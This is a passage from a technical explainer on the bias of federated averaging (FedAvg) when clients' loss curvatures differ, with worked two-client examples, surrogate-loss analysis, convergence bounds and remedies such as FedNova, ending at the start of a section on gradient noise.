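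So neither the cosine between clients' gradients nor client drift can show whether FedAvg is biased. Client drift is the movement of each client's model towards its own optimum during local steps. In this example both clients drift a long way, but the drifts cancel. Karimireddy and colleagues write that gradient dissimilarity exactly determines the amount of client drift and the slowdown it causes. However, their proof concerns a worst case. It shows that training slows this much for some clients with a given dissimilarity, but this does not include two clients with equal curvature.

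### The fixed-point relation

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, derived a condition that covers losses of any shape. If FedAvg with exact gradients converges, its limit $\theta_\infty$ satisfies

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c} p_c \nabla f_c(\theta_c^h) = 0, \qquad \theta_c^0 = \theta_\infty,$$

where $\theta_c^h$ is client $c$'s model after $h$ local steps from the limit. (They give all clients equal weight.) The reason is short. A client's update is $-\gamma$ times the sum of the gradients it computed along the way, and at a fixed point the updates average to zero.

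With $H = 1$ the relation reduces to $\nabla f(\theta_\infty) = 0$, which is the condition for the pooled optimum. With $H = 2$ it becomes

$$\sum_c p_c\Big[\nabla f_c(\theta_\infty) + \nabla f_c\big(\theta_\infty - \gamma\nabla f_c(\theta_\infty)\big)\Big] = 0,$$

and in general this equation has a different solution. FedAvg looks for a point from which the gradients along the clients' separate paths cancel, whereas at the pooled optimum they cancel at a single point. Because the gradients here are exact, larger batches cannot remove the discrepancy.

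Pathak and Wainwright then solved the relation for linear regression. Let the rows of $X_c$ be client $c$'s inputs and $y_c$ its labels, with the loss $f_c(\theta) = \tfrac12\|X_c\theta - y_c\|^2$. For equal weights, the limit is

$$\theta_\infty = \Big(\sum_c S_c X_c^\top X_c\Big)^{-1}\sum_c S_c X_c^\top y_c, \qquad S_c = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(I - \gamma X_c^\top X_c)^k.$$

If the matrices $S_c$ are the same for every client, they cancel, and the formula gives the ordinary least-squares solution on the pooled data. Each $S_c$ acts as a discounted count of local steps. In the two-client example with $H = 2$, it is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for client 1 and $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$ for client 2, because client 2's second gradient is 60% as large as its first. The formula gives $1.6 \cdot 4 / (1.9 \cdot 1 + 1.6 \cdot 4) = 0.771$, as before.

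With several parameters, the clients' influence shifts separately in each direction. For strongly convex quadratics, Patel and colleagues write the limit as an average of the clients' optima weighted by the matrices $I - (I - \gamma A_c)^H$, where $A_c$ is client $c$'s Hessian. Suppose client 1 has its optimum at $(0, 0)$, with curvature 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, and client 2 has its optimum at $(1, 1)$, with curvature 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The pooled optimum is $(0.8, 0.2)$, but with $H = 10$ local steps of size $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit moves to $(0.604, 0.396)$. Each client loses influence along the axis where its loss has high curvature and gains influence along the axis where the curvature is low.

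In *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, Patel (2025) suggests that this may be an advantage. If overfitting or corrupted data makes one client's loss extremely steep, taking several local steps limits that client's influence on the shared model, as Patel shows by simulating such an outlier. But a client's loss can also be steep because its data is more informative. In the worked example, client 2's loss is steeper only because its input is larger, and if both labels were equally noisy, the larger input would carry more information about $\theta$.

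### How large the bias is

Patel also notes that, for losses that are not quadratic, it is hard even to write down the fixed point. Mangold and colleagues instead derived an approximation that holds when $\gamma H$ is small. The idea is to follow each client for a few steps from a point near $\theta^*$. After $h$ steps, client $c$ has moved by about $-\gamma h \nabla f_c(\theta^*)$, so its gradient has changed by about $-\gamma h \nabla^2 f_c(\theta^*)\nabla f_c(\theta^*)$. Adding up $h = 0, 1, \dots, H-1$ produces the factor $H(H-1)/2$, and the fixed-point relation becomes

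$$H\,\nabla^2 f(\theta^*)(\theta_\infty - \theta^*) - \gamma\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\sum_c p_c \nabla^2 f_c(\theta^*)\nabla f_c(\theta^*) \approx 0.$$

Solving for the bias gives

$$\theta_\infty - \theta^* = \frac{\gamma(H-1)}{2}\,b + O(\gamma^2H^2), \qquad b = \nabla^2 f(\theta^*)^{-1}\sum_c p_c\big(\nabla^2 f_c(\theta^*) - \nabla^2 f(\theta^*)\big)\nabla f_c(\theta^*).$$

Because the clients' gradients average to zero at $\theta^*$, subtracting the pooled Hessian from each client's Hessian leaves the sum unchanged. Each client then contributes the product of its gradient and the difference between its Hessian and the pooled one, so a client's curvature matters only where it differs from the pooled curvature.

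In the worked example, the pooled curvature is 2.5, so the clients' differences from it are −1.5 and 1.5. Their gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. This gives

$$b = \frac{1}{2.5}\cdot\frac{(-1.5)(0.8) + (1.5)(-0.8)}{2} = -0.48,$$

and a bias of about $-0.024(H-1)$. For two local steps the formula puts the limit at 0.776, against an exact value of 0.771. For five steps it gives 0.704 against 0.693, and for ten, 0.584 against 0.604. It is much closer when the step size is small: with $\gamma = 0.01$ and ten steps, the formula gives a bias of −0.0216 and the exact value is −0.0220. For large $\gamma H$ it fails altogether, since it grows without limit while the true bias levels off at −0.3.

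Mangold and colleagues assume that every client takes part and that each loss is three times differentiable. Each loss must also be strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, and smooth, with curvature of at most $L$. The step size must be no larger than $1/(2L)$ or $1/H$. Under these conditions FedAvg with exact gradients converges to a single point from any start. (Noisy gradients add a further bias unless the losses are quadratic.)

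For quadratic losses, they also prove that if $\gamma\mu H \le 1$, the bias is at most $\gamma(H-1)\zeta_*\delta_*/\mu$. Here $\zeta_*$ again measures gradient dissimilarity at $\theta^*$, and $\delta_*$ is the root-mean-square difference between the clients' Hessians and the pooled Hessian there. In the example, the bound is $0.12(H-1)$, about four times the true bias for two local steps. The bound is loose, but it is correctly zero if either gradient or curvature dissimilarity is zero at the optimum.

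Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, found the exact worst case for quadratics. $H$ local steps multiply the part of a client's gradient that lies in a direction of curvature $a$ by $\gamma$ in the first step and by progressively less after that, for a total of

$$q(a) = \frac{1 - (1 - \gamma a)^H}{a}.$$

Gradients that cancelled before this rescaling may no longer cancel after it. When all curvatures lie between $\mu$ and $L$ and $\gamma \le 1/L$, the largest possible bias is

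$$\zeta_* \cdot \frac{q(\mu) - q(L)}{2\sqrt{\mu L\, q(\mu)\, q(L)}}.$$

This result holds for any number of clients and parameters, and any weights. The worst case can occur with only two clients and one parameter, when one client's loss is as flat as the assumptions allow and the other's is as steep as they allow.

The worked example has that shape. With $\mu = 1$, $L = 4$ and $\zeta_* = 0.8$, Wang's formula gives a worst-case bias of 0.034 for two local steps and 0.200 for ten. The example's biases are 0.029 and 0.196, and in the limit of many steps its bias reaches the worst case, 0.3. The example is therefore close to the most biased set of quadratic clients possible for this curvature range and level of disagreement. Clients with more varied curvatures can have a much smaller bias.

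### When there is no bias

With one local step per round, full participation and exact gradients, the bias is zero for any losses. Wang's result implies that for every number of local steps $H \ge 2$, some pair of quadratic clients with different curvatures produces a bias.

The bias is also zero when all clients share an optimum, because every client's gradient is zero there and no client moves away, however many steps it takes. Pathak and Wainwright call a shared optimum unrealistic and add that, if clients had one, they would have little reason to train together. Malekmohammadi, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2021), in *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning*, disagree because large networks can often fit every client's training data perfectly, in which case the clients share an optimum. Training together is still useful because many models would suit each client, and joint training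 selects one that works for all of them.

Which view applies depends on the model as well as the data. The one-parameter model in the worked example cannot fit both clients' data. Suppose each input has a second feature, so that client 1 has input $(1, 0)$ with label 0 and client 2 has input $(2, 1)$ with label 2. The parameters $(0, 2)$ then fit both clients' data exactly, and the bias disappears even though the clients' curvatures still differ.

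In the remaining case, clients have equal curvature, which removes the bias entirely if the losses are quadratic. Patel and colleagues use linear regression to relate this condition to the clients' data. In linear regression, a client's Hessian depends only on its inputs, and its optimum is the rule that links its inputs to its labels. The averaged model can therefore be biased only if clients differ in both their inputs and their rules. If hospitals see different patients but need the same rule, averaging introduces no bias, provided each hospital has enough data to recover the rule. Bias is also absent when clients have the same distribution of inputs but need different rules, even though their gradients conflict strongly.

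For other losses, equal curvature removes only the first-order term. Suppose two clients have the losses $g(\theta) + b\theta$ and $g(\theta) - b\theta$, where $b$ is now just a number and $g$ has its minimum at $\theta^*$. Their curvatures are equal everywhere. After one local step from $\theta^*$ they are at $\theta^* - \gamma b$ and $\theta^* + \gamma b$, and their next gradients average

$$\tfrac12\big[g'(\theta^* - \gamma b) + g'(\theta^* + \gamma b)\big] \approx \tfrac12\gamma^2 b^2 g'''(\theta^*).$$

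This is zero for a quadratic, whose third derivative vanishes, but not in general. In logistic regression, for example, two clients with the same inputs but different labels have losses that differ only by a linear term, so their bias is of order $\gamma^2$ instead of $\gamma$.

Clients' contributions to the bias can cancel even when their optima and curvatures both differ. If we add two clients to the worked example, one with curvature 4 and optimum 0 and the other with curvature 1 and optimum 1, the pooled optimum becomes 0.5, and by symmetry FedAvg settles there for every $H$. A bias remains only if the steeper clients tend to pull in the same direction.

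This may be why FedAvg often works better than the worst-case theory suggests. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) studies the average drift at the optimum, which is how far one round of FedAvg moves the shared model when it starts from $\theta^*$. In the paper's quadratic problem, this drift goes to zero as the number of clients grows, even if the clients' gradients differ widely or the clients take many local steps. This is expected if a client's curvature is unrelated to the location of its optimum. The paper also reports drift close to zero on many realistic federated datasets, far below the bounds that gradient dissimilarity implies. Client drifts average out less reliably across a handful of hospitals than across thousands of phones, and they fail to average out at any scale if curvature and optimum are correlated.

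### The plain mean of the clients' optima

In many explanations of client drift, the server moves toward the plain mean of the clients' optima. Karimireddy and colleagues draw this for two clients that take three local steps each. *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* (2022) defines client drift as a large distance between this mean and the pooled optimum. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also measures the server's progress by its distance from a weighted mean of the clients' optima.

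But when curvatures differ, FedAvg reaches the mean only in the limit where every client gets all the way to its own optimum in each round. In the worked example, three local steps lead to 0.743, which is much closer to the pooled optimum at 0.8 than to the mean at 0.5. Even twenty steps lead only to 0.532. The distance between the mean and the pooled optimum also takes no account of $H$. It is 0.3 in this example whether clients take a thousand local steps or one, and with one there is no bias at all. (If the server weights clients by their data, the limit is the weighted mean. In the opening section's example, with 300 examples at one client and 100 at the other, FedAvg moves from 2 towards 1 as $H$ grows.)

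More local steps do not lead to the mean of the clients' optima if the step size shrinks fast enough. Patel and colleagues computed the limit for five clients with two parameters and up to 100 local steps, under several rules for reducing $\gamma$ as $H$ grows. The limit approached the mean when $\gamma$ stayed above $1/(HL)$ and the pooled optimum when $\gamma$ fell below that. The limit depends roughly on the product $\gamma H$. In the worked example, ten steps of size 0.1 lead to 0.604, and a hundred steps of size 0.01 lead to 0.608.

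### What carries over to neural networks

Neural network losses are not convex, so FedAvg is no longer guaranteed to have a single limit. If the losses are smooth, the fixed-point relation still holds at any point to which FedAvg with exact gradients converges. The first-order formula also holds near a minimum of the pooled loss, for small $\gamma H$, if the Hessian there is invertible. Large networks often have directions in which the loss is flat, which makes the Hessian non-invertible.

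Malekmohammadi and colleagues tested how well the simple theory describes actual training. They ran FedAvg on three problems with various step sizes $\gamma$ and numbers of local steps $H$, and compared the final losses. They computed the fixed point exactly for least squares and approximated it with 6,000 communication rounds for logistic regression. In both cases, when $\gamma$ and $H$ were moderate, the final loss depended almost entirely on the product $\gamma(H-1)$, which also appears in Mangold and colleagues' formula.

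The third problem was training a convolutional network on the MNIST digits for 200 rounds. The product was too crude to predict the final loss. The theory may not suit networks, or 200 rounds may have been too few to reach a fixed point. Small values of $\gamma$ and $H$ reduce the bias but also slow training, so a loss measured too early reflects both effects.

Zhu, Vardhan and Mazumdar (2024), in *Effectiveness of Distributed Gradient Descent with Local Steps for Overparameterized Models*, studied linear regression in which every client trains to convergence in every round. When the model has fewer parameters than each client has examples, FedAvg returns the mean of the clients' separate solutions, which generally differs from the centralised solution. When the model has more parameters than all the clients have examples combined, and training starts from zero, FedAvg converges to exactly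 the model that centralised training finds, however much the clients' data differ.

In this second setting, many parameter vectors fit all the data, so a shared optimum exists. The starting point determines which of these vectors FedAvg finds. Every gradient in linear regression is a linear combination of the client's inputs, so a model that starts from zero always remains a linear combination of all clients' inputs. Only one such combination fits every example, and centralised gradient descent reaches it too.

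Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers when some linear rule separates the two classes perfectly across all clients. The loss then has no minimum and the parameters grow forever, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, as in centralised training. This holds for any number $H$ of local steps, provided the step size $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, which keeps $\gamma H$ bounded. The difference between the two directions shrinks very slowly, as $1/\log(Hk)$ after $k$ rounds. For larger steps, they needed a modified algorithm and a weak penalty on the size of the parameters.

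These results support Malekmohammadi and colleagues' point about large networks, though only for linear models. In a deep network, the features change during training, so the argument about combinations of inputs no longer applies. No network, however large, can fit the data of two clients that give different labels to the same input.

Measuring the bias of a real network directly is even harder, because nobody knows its pooled optimum. *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* acknowledges this and instead measures how much the directions of the clients' updates vary and how similar the clients' models are after local training. These measurements describe client drift but can't identify bias. In the equal-curvature example, the updates at the pooled optimum point in opposite directions and the clients' models end up far apart, yet their average is exactly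 the pooled optimum.

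## How do local steps trade accuracy for speed?

Taking more or larger local steps per round usually brings FedAvg close to its settling point in fewer rounds, but that point tends to lie further from the pooled optimum. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, worked out this trade-off for quadratic losses. For such losses, FedAvg performs gradient descent on a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise than the pooled loss but generally has its minimum in a different place.

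### The surrogate loss

Let client $c$ have the loss $f_c(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta - \theta_c^*)^\top A_c(\theta - \theta_c^*)$, with Hessian $A_c$ and optimum $\theta_c^*$. With exact gradients, each local step multiplies the client's gradient by $I - \gamma A_c$. The $H$ gradients it computes in a round that starts from $\theta$ therefore add up to

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\nabla f_c(\theta_c^h) = Q_c A_c(\theta - \theta_c^*), \qquad Q_c = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}(I - \gamma A_c)^h.$$

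Charles and Konečný call $Q_c$ the distortion matrix. It is the same matrix as $S_c$ in Pathak and Wainwright's regression formula, and with one local step it is the identity. The right-hand side is the gradient of

$$\tilde f_c(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta - \theta_c^*)^\top Q_c A_c(\theta - \theta_c^*),$$

so the client's update is $-\gamma\nabla\tilde f_c(\theta)$. One round of FedAvg is then one gradient step of size $\gamma$ on the surrogate loss $\tilde f = \sum_c p_c \tilde f_c$. With stochastic gradients, this holds on average.

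Each client's surrogate has the same optimum as its original loss but different curvature. Where the original curvature is $a$, the surrogate's is $\big(1 - (1 - \gamma a)^H\big)/\gamma$. For small $a$ this is about $Ha$, but for $\gamma a < 1$ it never exceeds $1/\gamma$. Local steps therefore multiply the curvature by almost $H$ in flat directions and by much less in steep ones.

This matters because gradient descent is slow when curvatures are uneven. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of a loss's largest curvature to its smallest. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent on a quadratic is guaranteed to multiply the error by at most $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$ per step. If every client's curvatures lie between $\mu$ and $L$ and $\gamma < 1/L$, the surrogate's condition number is at most

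$$\frac{1 - (1 - \gamma L)^H}{1 - (1 - \gamma\mu)^H}.$$

This bound starts at $L/\mu$ for one local step and falls towards 1 as $H$ grows. A larger $\gamma$ also lowers it.

Suppose every client's loss has curvature 1 along one axis and 4 along the other. With one local step per round, the best fixed step size guarantees that each round multiplies the error by at most 0.6. With ten local steps of size 0.1, the surrogate has curvatures 6.5 and 9.9, so its condition number is 1.53 and the best guaranteed factor is 0.21. The averaged model has no bias here because all the clients have the same Hessian.

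### The price in the two-client example

The surrogate's minimum moves when the clients' curvatures differ. The table shows FedAvg on the previous section's one-parameter example (curvatures 1 and 4, optima 0 and 1, pooled optimum 0.8), starting at 0 with $\gamma = 0.1$. The second column gives the factor by which the distance to the settling point shrinks each round, and the last four columns give the distance to the pooled optimum.

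| Local steps $H$ | Factor per round | Settles at | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.693 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.604 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the clients can run only one round, ten local steps are the best of these choices. Five steps are best for two or five rounds, and a single step is best for ten rounds.

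Ten local steps of size 0.1 are faster than one because together they move the model further. Conditioning cannot explain the speed-up, because a loss with one parameter has only one curvature. Its condition number is therefore always 1, and gradient descent can minimise it in one step of the right size. Here, a single local step of size 0.4 would move the average straight to 0.8.

The server can also move the model further each round by multiplying the average client update by a server step size $\eta$ before adding it to the model. FedAvg with plain averaging has $\eta = 1$. Changing $\eta$ does not move the settling point, because the average update there is zero and so is any multiple of it. With $\gamma = 0.01$, $H = 10$ and $\eta = 4$, the factor per round is 0.14 and the bias is 0.022. This is slightly faster than with the settings in the last row of the table, and the bias is about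 a ninth as large.

With several parameters, small local steps slow convergence. In the example where every client has curvatures 1 and 4, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the surrogate's condition number from 1.53 to 3.5. Even with the best $\eta$, each round then multiplies the error by 0.56 instead of 0.21. Clients have to move a substantial distance to even out the curvatures, but when their Hessians differ, that movement can bias the averaged model.

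Charles and Konečný express this as a bound. Let $\kappa_0 = L/\mu$, let $\kappa$ be the surrogate's bound above, and suppose all the clients' optima lie within a distance $C$ of some point. The surrogate's minimum $\tilde\theta^*$ then satisfies

$$\|\tilde\theta^* - \theta^*\| \le 8C\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0} - \sqrt{\kappa}}{\sqrt{\kappa_0} + \sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

With one parameter, the constant falls from 8 to 2, which is the smallest possible. In the two-client example, $C = 0.5$ and the sharper bound gives 0.14 for five steps and 0.24 for ten, while the actual biases are 0.11 and 0.20. The bound on the bias rises as $\kappa$ falls, but it describes the worst case, and clients with equal Hessians get the better conditioning with no increase in bias.

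### How fast FedAvg is in the worst case

Karimireddy and colleagues bounded the number of rounds that FedAvg needs on strongly convex losses that need not be quadratic. Their bound uses the gradient dissimilarity constants $G$ and $B$. When every client takes part with exact gradients, the pooled loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{L}\,G}{\mu\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + \frac{B^2L}{\mu},$$

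up to logarithmic factors. The first term corresponds to an error of order $LG^2/(\mu^2R^2)$ after $R$ rounds. They also proved that for some clients, FedAvg with two or more local steps has an error of at least order $G^2/(\mu R^2)$. The two results agree on how the error depends on $G$ and $R$ but differ by a factor of $L/\mu$.

A rough calculation for plain averaging gives the same $1/R^2$. Getting near the settling point within $R$ rounds requires $\gamma H$ to be at least about $1/(\mu R)$. The bias is roughly proportional to $\gamma H$, so it is about $1/R$, and the excess loss, which grows with the square of the bias, is about $1/R^2$. A longer run reduces the bias by allowing smaller local steps, but the error still falls only polynomially. Gradient descent on the pooled loss shrinks the error by a constant factor per round and needs about $L/\mu$ rounds, again up to a logarithm.

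Since $B$ is at least 1, Karimireddy and colleagues' bound for FedAvg is never better than the one for gradient descent. This is hard to reconcile with experiments such as McMahan and colleagues', in which local steps cut the number of rounds more than tenfold.

For a fair comparison, the alternative should use as many gradients as FedAvg does. Mini-batch SGD, the opening section's method of computing all $H$ stochastic gradients at the shared model, does this. For convex losses that need not be strongly convex, its error after $R$ rounds is of order

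$$\frac{LD^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{NHR}},$$

where $D$ bounds the distance from the start to the pooled optimum and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient noise. More gradients per round reduce only the second term. If there is no noise, the error stays at $LD^2/R$ however much the clients compute, so there seems to be room for FedAvg to do better.

Whether it does depends on which differences between clients the theory allows. The table gives worst-case error rates with exact gradients, leaving out constants. As before, $\zeta_*$ measures gradient dissimilarity at the pooled optimum and $\delta$ measures curvature dissimilarity, here as a root-mean-square over clients.

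| Method | Limit on the clients' differences | Error after $R$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD | None | $LD^2/R$ |
| FedAvg | $\zeta_*$ | $LD^2/R + (L\zeta_*^2D^4)^{1/3}/R^{2/3}$ |
| FedAvg | $\zeta_*$ and $\delta$ | $LD^2/(HR) + \delta D^2/\sqrt{R} + \zeta_* D/\sqrt{R}$ |

Patel and colleagues proved that the second row is the best possible guarantee for FedAvg, even with a tuned server step size. This guarantee contains the whole mini-batch rate plus another term. Taking more local steps does not improve it, even at $\zeta_* = 0$, when all clients share an optimum and FedAvg has no bias.

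### Clients that share an optimum can still be slow

Patel and colleagues explain this with two clients and two parameters. Client 1's loss depends only on the first coordinate and client 2's only on the second:

$$f_1(\theta) = \tfrac{L}{2}(\theta_1 - \theta_1^*)^2, \qquad f_2(\theta) = \tfrac{L}{2}(\theta_2 - \theta_2^*)^2.$$

Here the subscripts on $\theta$ number the coordinates. There is no bias because both clients' gradients are zero at $\theta^*$, and no conflict because the gradients are always at right angles.

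In each round, client 1 corrects a fraction $1 - (1 - \gamma L)^H$ of the error in the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. Client 2 does the reverse. Averaging halves both corrections, so each round multiplies the error by

$$\frac{1 + (1 - \gamma L)^H}{2}.$$

Even if both clients train to convergence, each round only halves the error, so about a thousandth of the original error remains after ten rounds. With $N$ clients whose losses each depend on a different single coordinate, the fraction of the error left after each round is at least $1 - 1/N$, or 0.99 for a hundred clients.

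Doubling the server step undoes the halving. The factor becomes $(1 - \gamma L)^H$, which for $\gamma L = 0.1$ is 0.35 with ten local steps and 0.005 with fifty. If both clients train to convergence, the model reaches $\theta^*$ in a single round. Plain averaging was slow here only because each client's correction was averaged with the other client's zero. In the one-parameter example, by contrast, training with ten local steps per round converged quickly but to the wrong point, and no server step size could have fixed that.

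A larger server step does not always help. To rule out a general benefit, Patel and colleagues changed the second client's loss so that the directions the two clients' losses depend on are no longer perpendicular. Suppose each loss depends on a single direction, the two directions are 10 degrees apart, and both clients train to convergence. Plain averaging then removes almost all of the error along the direction midway between them, but only 0.8% per round of the error perpendicular to it. The best server step size is again 2, and it still leaves up to $\cos 10° \approx 98.5\%$ of the error after each round.

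In the slow direction, the clients' gradients have a cosine of −0.985, so their updates almost cancel. This conflict slows training but doesn't bias the averaged model. Local steps don't help because each client's loss is flat except in one direction, so the surrogate is a multiple of the pooled loss and has the same condition number, about 131.

### Similar curvature makes local steps pay off

In both examples, the clients' Hessians differ greatly. Patel modified the perpendicular example by reducing the two separate curvatures from $L$ to $\delta$ and adding a third coordinate in which both clients have curvature $L$. Under plain averaging, the error in the third coordinate is multiplied by $(1 - \gamma L)^H$ each round, as if the clients communicated after every local step. The first two coordinates still converge slowly, but they contribute little to the loss when $\delta$ is small.

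Patel and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that limits on $\zeta_*$ and $\delta$ together would be enough to show an advantage for FedAvg. Earlier work proved this for strongly convex losses, and *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* proved it for general convex losses in July 2026. Its result is the last row of the table, where $H$ finally divides the $LD^2/R$ term.

Earlier proofs of an advantage relied on the restrictive uniform bound on gradient dissimilarity. The new proof only has to control the gradients along the path that training takes. At a distance $r$ from the pooled optimum, the root-mean-square difference between the clients' gradients and their average is at most $\zeta_* + \delta r$. This limits how far the clients' models can spread apart during a round, which in turn limits how far training can stray from the optimum. If $\gamma$ is small enough, each limit ensures that the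 other continues to hold.

For example, with 100 rounds of 50 local steps, $\zeta_* = 0$ and $\delta$ equal to 1% of $L$, mini-batch SGD has an error of $0.01\,LD^2$ and FedAvg has an error of $0.0012\,LD^2$, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears when $\delta$ reaches $L/\sqrt{R}$, which is 10% of $L$ here. The paper's lower bound shows that for larger $\delta$, FedAvg cannot guarantee a better rate than mini-batch SGD.

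The condition is hard to meet in long runs, such as those on phones, because $\delta$ would have to be below about 4% of $L$ for 500 rounds and 1% for 10,000. A similar condition, $\zeta_* \lesssim LD/\sqrt{R}$, applies to gradients. These are worst-case thresholds, so FedAvg may do better on clients whose differences happen to cancel, but they suggest that local steps help most when there are few rounds.

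Equal curvature does not guarantee fast convergence either. The paper's other lower bound uses two clients whose losses differ only by a linear term, so $\delta = 0$. Their shared part has curvature $L/2$ to the left of its minimum and $L$ to the right. Local steps push one client to the side with lower curvature and the other to the side with higher curvature, so their later gradients no longer cancel. The paper argues that this would not happen if the shared loss were twice differentiable. That claim is too strong, because the previous section's example of equal curvatures with a nonzero third derivative also had a bias, though it was of order $\gamma^2$ rather than the order $\gamma$ produced by the jump in curvature.

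### Choosing step sizes and how often to synchronise

Large local steps are most useful early in training, when the model is far from any optimum, and the bias matters most at the end, so the simplest response is to shrink the local step size over time. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (Charles and Konečný, 2020) proposes an automatic way to do this and reports that it improved FedAvg's convergence on several realistic tasks with non-convex losses. The paper also reports that when communication is limited, tuning the client and server step sizes separately is often enough for near-optimal results.

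Using separate client and server step sizes also improves the theoretical bound. Karimireddy and colleagues' upper bound requires a server step size of at least $\sqrt{S}$ when $S$ clients take part in each round, and local steps that are correspondingly smaller. The clients then drift less while the server makes the same progress. For identical clients, this removed a factor of $S$ from one term of the best earlier bound. As the local steps shrink toward zero and the server step grows to compensate, FedAvg approaches mini-batch SGD, which has no fixed-point bias but gains nothing from local steps.

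Another option is to change how often the clients synchronise. Patel and colleagues analyse a schedule that starts with many local steps per round and switches to mini-batch SGD once the bias dominates the remaining error. For strongly convex quadratics with exact gradients, the first phase takes about $\kappa_0/H$ rounds and the second about $\kappa_0$, each multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The second factor depends on the ratio of the bias to the target accuracy, so the second phase is shorter when the bias is small.

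In the two-client example, three rounds with five local steps reduce the error to 0.13, and seven more rounds with one step reduce it to 0.018. By comparison, the error after ten rounds is 0.045 with one step throughout and 0.11 with five. To know when to switch, the server needs an estimate of the bias, which depends on the unknown pooled optimum. In practice, it would have to rely on something it can observe, such as the loss levelling off.

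Server momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, also speeds up training without moving the settling point. For quadratics, Charles and Konečný give a convergence rate of $(\sqrt\kappa - 1)/(\sqrt\kappa + 1)$ per round for heavy-ball momentum, a common form. At a condition number of $\kappa = 4$, this rate is 0.33, compared with 0.6 without momentum. The benefit shrinks as $H$ grows because the surrogate is then already well conditioned.

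They also examined FedProx, a variant of FedAvg with a penalty that pulls each client's model back towards the shared one during local training. In every quadratic setting they tried, FedAvg could match FedProx's combination of speed and worst-case bias with a different $\gamma$ or $H$. The penalty may still protect against a badly chosen $\gamma$ or $H$. Both findings held when they trained a convolutional network on handwritten characters, with 50 local steps per round and tuned step sizes. Server momentum sped up training, and the penalty made little or no difference.

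## What else biases the average?

The bias described so far disappears when clients take one local step per round, and it shrinks with the step size. Several other mechanisms also pull the averaged model away from the pooled optimum, and each persists with one local step, with a small step size, or both. They are easy to mistake for gradient conflict because most of them have a larger effect when clients' data differ, but they need different remedies.

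### Unequal numbers of local steps

Clients rarely take the same number of steps, because some hold more data or have faster devices. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that FedAvg then minimises a different loss from the intended one.

Let client $c$ take $H_c$ steps. If $\gamma$ is small, the client's model barely moves during a round, so its update is about $-\gamma H_c \nabla f_c(\theta)$. The server's average is then

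$$-\gamma\sum_c p_c H_c \nabla f_c(\theta) = -\gamma \bar H \sum_c \tilde p_c \nabla f_c(\theta), \qquad \tilde p_c = \frac{p_c H_c}{\bar H}, \quad \bar H = \sum_d p_d H_d.$$

This is a gradient step on $\sum_c \tilde p_c f_c$, in which each client's weight is multiplied by its number of steps. The mismatch between this loss and the pooled loss is called objective inconsistency.

FedAvg has no bias for the earlier pair of clients, with curvature 1 and optima at 0 and 1, when both take the same number of steps. If client 1 takes one step and client 2 takes nine, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9, and FedAvg settles near 0.9 instead of 0.5. Reducing $\gamma$ does not help, because it makes the approximation more accurate and moves the model closer to 0.9.

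If every client makes the same number of passes through its data, FedAvg counts the amount of data twice, once in $p_c$ and once in $H_c$. A client with 900 examples and one with 100 should have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but their effective weights are about 0.99 and 0.01.

The size of the error still depends on how much the clients disagree. Where the reweighted gradients sum to zero, the pooled gradient is $\sum_c (p_c - \tilde p_c)\nabla f_c$, which is zero if all clients share an optimum. If they don't, some error generally remains no matter how long training runs.

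Wang, Liu and colleagues' remedy, FedNova, divides each client's update by its number of steps before averaging, then multiplies the result by a common number of steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \bar H \sum_c p_c \frac{\Delta_c}{H_c}.$$

This restores the weights $p_c$, but only to first order in $\gamma$. The table gives the exact settling points for the two clients above.

| Step size $\gamma$ | FedAvg | FedNova | Pooled optimum |
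|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.860 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.896 | 0.490 | 0.5 |
| Towards 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

FedNova biases the average in the other direction because client 2's gradients shrink as it approaches its own optimum, so the average of its nine gradients is smaller than its first gradient. When all clients take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so it does not correct the bias from unequal curvature.

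Dividing by the number of steps is also wrong for clients that use momentum, because each gradient contributes to several later steps. With a momentum of 0.9 that starts from zero each round, nine steps have 34.9 times the total gradient weight of one step. FedNova divides by this total instead. Without that correction, the two clients would settle near 0.97.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$ and two local passes, so each client took between 16 and 408 steps. After 100 rounds, FedNova raised test accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3% with plain SGD and from 65.3% to 73.3% with momentum. It also converged faster, so some of the gain may come from speed rather than from converging to a better point. In a variant where clients corrected each local step to approximate the pooled gradient, both weightings reached 74.7%. That makes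 sense, since the weights matter little when all clients move in roughly the same direction.

### Gradient noise

With a constant step size, stochastic gradients keep the shared model moving indefinitely, so FedAvg converges to a distribution of models rather than to a single model. Mangold and colleagues proved that the mean of this distribution can differ from $\theta^*$ even when all clients have the same data.

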